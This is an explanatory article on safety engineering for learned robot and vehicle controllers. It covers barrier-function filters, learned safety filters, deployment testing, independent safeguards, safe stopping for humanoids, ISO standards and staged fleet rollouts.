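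For the warehouse vehicle, let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the strongest braking available. A sensible choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2b)

If u is the acceleration that the policy asks for, then h changes at a rate of −v − vu/b. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives the highest acceleration the filter will allow:

u ≤ −b + bγh/v

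With a speed of 2 metres per second, braking of 2 metres per second squared and γ equal to 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | speed up at 1 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | hold speed |
| 2 m | 1 m | brake at 1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | brake at 2 m/s², the maximum |

If the policy commands an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the filter passes the command at 4 metres but replaces it with gentle braking at 2 metres. The filter acts as a projection. It executes the allowed command closest to the one proposed, so the policy keeps control whenever its command is safe.

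The proof depends on assumptions about sensing and physics, and small errors in either can cause a collision:

- On a wet floor that cuts braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, a vehicle that starts its emergency stop at 1 metre hits the wall at 1 metre per second.
- If the sensor reads 30 centimetres too long, the vehicle starts that stop at 0.7 metres and hits the wall at 1.1 metres per second.
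- If the obstacle is a person walking toward the vehicle at 1 metre per second, they cover the whole metre in the second it takes to stop.

Engineers can allow for such errors by requiring the inequality to hold for every state the machine might plausibly be in. If the distance is uncertain by 30 centimetres, the filter uses the shortest distance in that range. The vehicle then slows earlier, and very poor sensing may keep it from moving. But someone still has to specify how poor the sensing is, and the inequality can't determine whether the machine's model of the world is valid, as Or points out.

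### A learned filter on a real robot arm

Barrier functions also require equations for how the machine and its surroundings respond to a command. No one has such equations for an arm that works from camera images in a cluttered space. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) replaced them with a filter that learns from simulated failures.

They trained a policy on 45 demonstrations for each of two tasks: picking a particular sweet from among others, and putting it in a bowl. The filter scores each moment by whether the object is in view, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A small network combines the scores, giving more weight to the view during the approach and to the grasp near contact. A further network predicts the worst combined score in the rest of the run:

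value now = the lower of (score now) and (0.99 × value at the next step)

A negative value means that failure is predicted. The filter then adjusts the proposed movement in up to ten small steps to raise the value.

Learning this value takes examples of failure, which would be risky to collect on the real arm. Ahmed and Begum instead built a virtual copy of the scene from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran the policy there roughly 500 times per task, with displaced objects and other disturbances, and about 40% of the runs failed.

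The real arm then ran each task 50 times with the filter and 50 times without. The policy succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs by itself and in 100% with the filter. (25% of 50 runs is 12.5, so at least one of these figures must be approximate.) The improvement is far too large to be chance. But by the rule of three, 50 successes in 50 runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6% on each task. The tests also covered only minor failures, the worst of which was mishandling a sweet.

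On held-out data, the filter classed 0.84% of unsafe actions as safe. It is reliable only when objects are within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations. The virtual copy also predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality, so the filter may underestimate risk just before contact. Ahmed and Begum describe the filter's assurance as empirical, not formal.

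Its comparison with other filters is probably the most useful result for other machines. Disagreement among five trained copies of a policy, a popular warning sign of trouble, gave almost no warning here. It ranked an unsafe action above a safe one 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action.

### Deciding whether to deploy at all

A filter acts while the machine runs. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a finished policy for an industrial process to decide whether it should run at all. If the evidence is unclear, a conventional controller stays in use.

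The test cases are a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 12 adjustable inputs. The policy must keep each process within set limits. On the paper machine, for instance, it must keep the paper's weight within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. Each run gets a score that combines how often the policy broke these limits, how bad its worst results were and how long it took to recover. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

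The method first searches for conditions near the boundary between success and failure, such as noisy sensors combined with slow valves, and favours those likely to occur in the plant. This took about 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 280 to 320 for two of the rival tests. A network then estimates the policy's failure probability. Because the network can underestimate this probability, Jang and colleagues measured how far it did so for 500 other policies, and they add a margin based on those errors. They deploy a policy only if the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%.

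In the tests, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe (they failed in more than 5% of runs), compared with 8.6% for the best rival. The method reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. When conditions differed by 30% from those specified, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 19.4%, or 9.2% if the team kept updating the margin.

The default tolerance of 5% is far too loose for a machine that could kill. A run on the paper machine represents eight hours, so a 5% failure probability means one failure every 160 hours on average. That is 625 times the highest rate allowed at SIL 1, the weakest level in IEC 61508, and about six million times aviation's target for a catastrophic failure. The comparison is a little unfair, because a failure here may only leave the paper damp.

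Users can lower the limit, but the method would then need much more data. By the rule of three, labeling each of the 500 comparison policies as safe at one failure in a million runs would take three million runs without a failure per policy, or 1.5 billion in total. The method's guarantee also allows up to a 10% chance that a candidate policy is both unsafe and deployed. With 500 comparison policies, no choice of settings can reduce that bound below about 0.2%.

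The fallback controller needs checking too, because a conventional controller can be unsafe even when engineers understand how it works. Jang and colleagues fall back on a cautious form of model predictive control, which plans ahead with equations for the process. When they scored it as a candidate, it had an unsafe share of 11.2%, worse than the policies that passed the test.

Separate equipment can close most of the gap. Suppose 1% of those failures would be dangerous without a shutdown, or one every 16,000 hours, and an independent shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands. The shutdown system would then fail to stop a dangerous failure once every 16 million hours, which is within the range for SIL 3.

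### What a second safeguard adds

That calculation multiplies the two probabilities, which is correct only if the shutdown system fails for different reasons from the policy. Let m be the chance that a safeguard misses a dangerous failure for reasons of its own, and s the share of the policy's dangerous failures whose cause also blinds the safeguard:

chance that the failure gets past = s + (1 − s)m

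Suppose the warehouse company adds a filter that misses 1% of dangerous failures because of its own faults. In one version, the filter uses a separate laser scanner. In another, it uses the policy's camera, and glare or dirt on that camera causes 30% of the policy's dangerous failures.

| Safeguards | Failures that get past | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.4 |
| One filter with its own scanner | 1% | 0.004 |
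| One filter on the policy's camera | 30.7% | 0.12 |
| Two filters on the policy's camera | 30.0% | 0.12 |
| One filter on the camera and one with its own scanner | 0.3% | 0.001 |

The filter with its own sensor cuts injuries a hundredfold, while the one on the shared camera cuts them about threefold. A second filter on the same camera prevents almost no further injuries. Even if only 1% of the policy's failures shared a cause with the filter's failures, the remaining injuries would double, from 0.004 to 0.008 a year.

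Sharing a map can be worse than sharing a camera. If the policy and the motor controller rely on the same out-of-date map, as in Or's warehouse example, s is 100%, and another check against that map would miss every such failure.

TAIL-Safe partly depends on the policy it monitors. It uses the policy's own image-processing layers to judge whether a scene is familiar, and all its visual information comes from the camera on the arm's wrist. It can catch a bad movement toward an object that the camera shows correctly, and most of Ahmed and Begum's tests were of this kind. If the camera is wrong, it has no other source of information.

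To be independent of the controller, a safeguard usually needs a different sensor, computer and power supply, and preferably a different kind of rule. For example, a rubber bumper that cuts the motor's power has little in common with a neural network. But it acts only on contact, so designers often combine it with a low speed limit.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most safeguards end by stopping the machine, which assumes that a stopped machine is safe. Machinery standards distinguish a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts power. Either works for most fixed robot arms, but a humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if the power is cut.

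As an early safeguard, Agility connected its humanoid robot Digit to an external safety controller, but the robot fell whenever communication between them broke down. The company later put a safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

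A humanoid robot can still fall dangerously when its speed is limited, because much of its energy comes from its height. A 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up can release about 600 joules by falling over from a standstill. That is 120 times the energy of the robot arm moving at 1 metre per second. Sitting down before the power goes off removes most of this energy, but it takes time and working balance control, so it may not help when the balance controller has failed.

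A car that stops in a fast lane becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 65 mph, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 104 metres to stop, and a bend or the crest of a hill may hide the stationary car until it is closer than that. Moving out of the lane is usually safer, but it was more dangerous for the pedestrian under the Cruise car. When many cars stop at once, they can also block traffic, as Waymo cars did at junctions in San Francisco when a power cut put out traffic lights in December 2025.

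In a chemical plant, switching everything off might stop the pump that cools a reactor. Plant designers therefore choose a safe position for each valve separately. A cooling valve typically springs open when it loses power, and a fuel valve springs shut.

The designer has to choose a safe response for each situation, and the machine has to detect which situation it is in. A fallback that depends on the learned controller for this detection can fail along with it.

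### Standards for robots that share a workplace

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots, with one part for the robot and another for its installation. Its 2025 revision, the first since 2011, states more explicitly which safety functions a robot needs and how dependable they must be. It includes earlier guidance on how much force and pressure a robot may apply to each part of the body, and it adds cybersecurity requirements. It also treats "collaborative" as a property of the application, not the robot, because the same arm can be safe beside people when fitted with a soft gripper and dangerous when fitted with a knife.

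ISO 10218 was written with robot arms on fixed bases in mind. According to BSI, the British standards body, it doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that must balance to stay upright, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. It applies to industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early stage with at least one more round of international voting before publication. The draft covers only workplaces that restrict or exclude the public, so it wouldn't apply to a humanoid in a shop or a home. A second part, on installing such robots for a particular job, is to follow.

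The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, which may be before safety standards for humanoid robots are ready. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that, according to a guide for manufacturers, none of five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots had been published. China is also still drafting standards and has proposed at least 100 key ones for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

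### A humanoid without a fence

Agility Robotics announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. The company designed the robot to work near people without barriers while keeping a safe distance from them. It detects people with new sensors and AI models, signals with lights and sounds before it moves, and stops or sits down if someone comes too close. It can also carry about 50 pounds, up from 35, which increases the harm it could do by dropping a load or falling. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable than similar wheeled robots, and riskier near people.

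Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the injury rate of about one every 22,000 hours. Earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide hardly any evidence about how safe the robots are around people.

Removing the fence replaces a barrier that works against any failure with a detector that can itself fail. Suppose 100 robots each meet people 200 times a day, and each robot's detector misses one person in 100,000. The fleet would miss someone about every five days. Most of those misses would be harmless, because the robot would usually be moving elsewhere.

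A test could show that the detector is at least this good if it recorded 300,000 encounters without a miss, which would take the same fleet only 15 days. But the result would apply to ordinary encounters, in which people walk past in full view. Someone crouching behind a pallet might appear only a few times during the test, or not at all.

Agility is helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the use of AI in safety functions. The specification would require developers to measure how often their models fail, identify the causes, and keep checking the models after release in case performance drifts or new conditions appear. These requirements are sensible, and Agility has an obvious commercial interest in a standard its product can meet.

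### Limits that act after release

Releasing machines in stages exposes fewer people to them while the evidence about their safety is weakest. According to eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, early units of Digit 5 are due to reach customers in December 2026, and Agility will deploy the robot more widely after it has collected operational and safety data. The company plans to expand from factories to other places where only trained staff work, such as the back rooms of hospitals and shops, and later to public spaces and homes.

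A larger or longer stage reveals more. Working 20 hours a day, 100 robots would take 150 days to reach the 300,000 failure-free hours needed for SIL 1, and ten robots would take more than four years.

The same approach works for software. If ten warehouse robots received the faulty overnight update before the rest, it would seriously injure about one person instead of 100.

Detecting subtler faults takes a larger group of robots and more time. Suppose an update makes failures ten times as frequent, and the company installs it on 100 robots for four weeks. It should expect about six failures, compared with 0.6 for a good update. A rule that halts the rollout after three failures would catch the bad update 94% of the time and halt a good one about 2.5% of the time. With only ten robots, the bad update would probably cause at most one failure in those four weeks.

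Incident reporting lets people find a defect that no single company could recognize. If a fault causes six incidents a month across 20 companies, each company sees 0.3 a month on average and about three quarters see none, while someone who receives every report sees all six. The US has such a reporting system for driverless cars but not for humanoid robots.

Once someone recognizes a defect, the remaining harm depends on how long the defective version keeps running. A defect that would seriously injure 40 people a year across the warehouse fleet would injure about six people in eight weeks and an average of 0.1 in one day. In Waymo's school-bus case, eight weeks passed between the first known violation and the last car's update. Finding the cause and writing a fix took most of that time.

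A company can act sooner by restricting where its machines go, as Waymo did with flooded roads, or by returning to the previous software version. Going back is quick only if the company has kept the old version ready and tested it with the current maps and hardware. It also has to know which machines run which version, including any that customers have resold or left offline. The Chinese draft proposes a unique identifier for every humanoid, which would make the machines easier to trace.

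An order to halt a whole fleet also has to be safe for every machine that receives it. Some cars will be in fast traffic and some humanoids will be carrying loads, so each machine needs to complete its own controlled stop. A machine that has lost its connection won't receive the order. One precaution is to give each machine a permit that the company must renew regularly, for example every few hours. A disconnected machine then parks itself when its permit expires.
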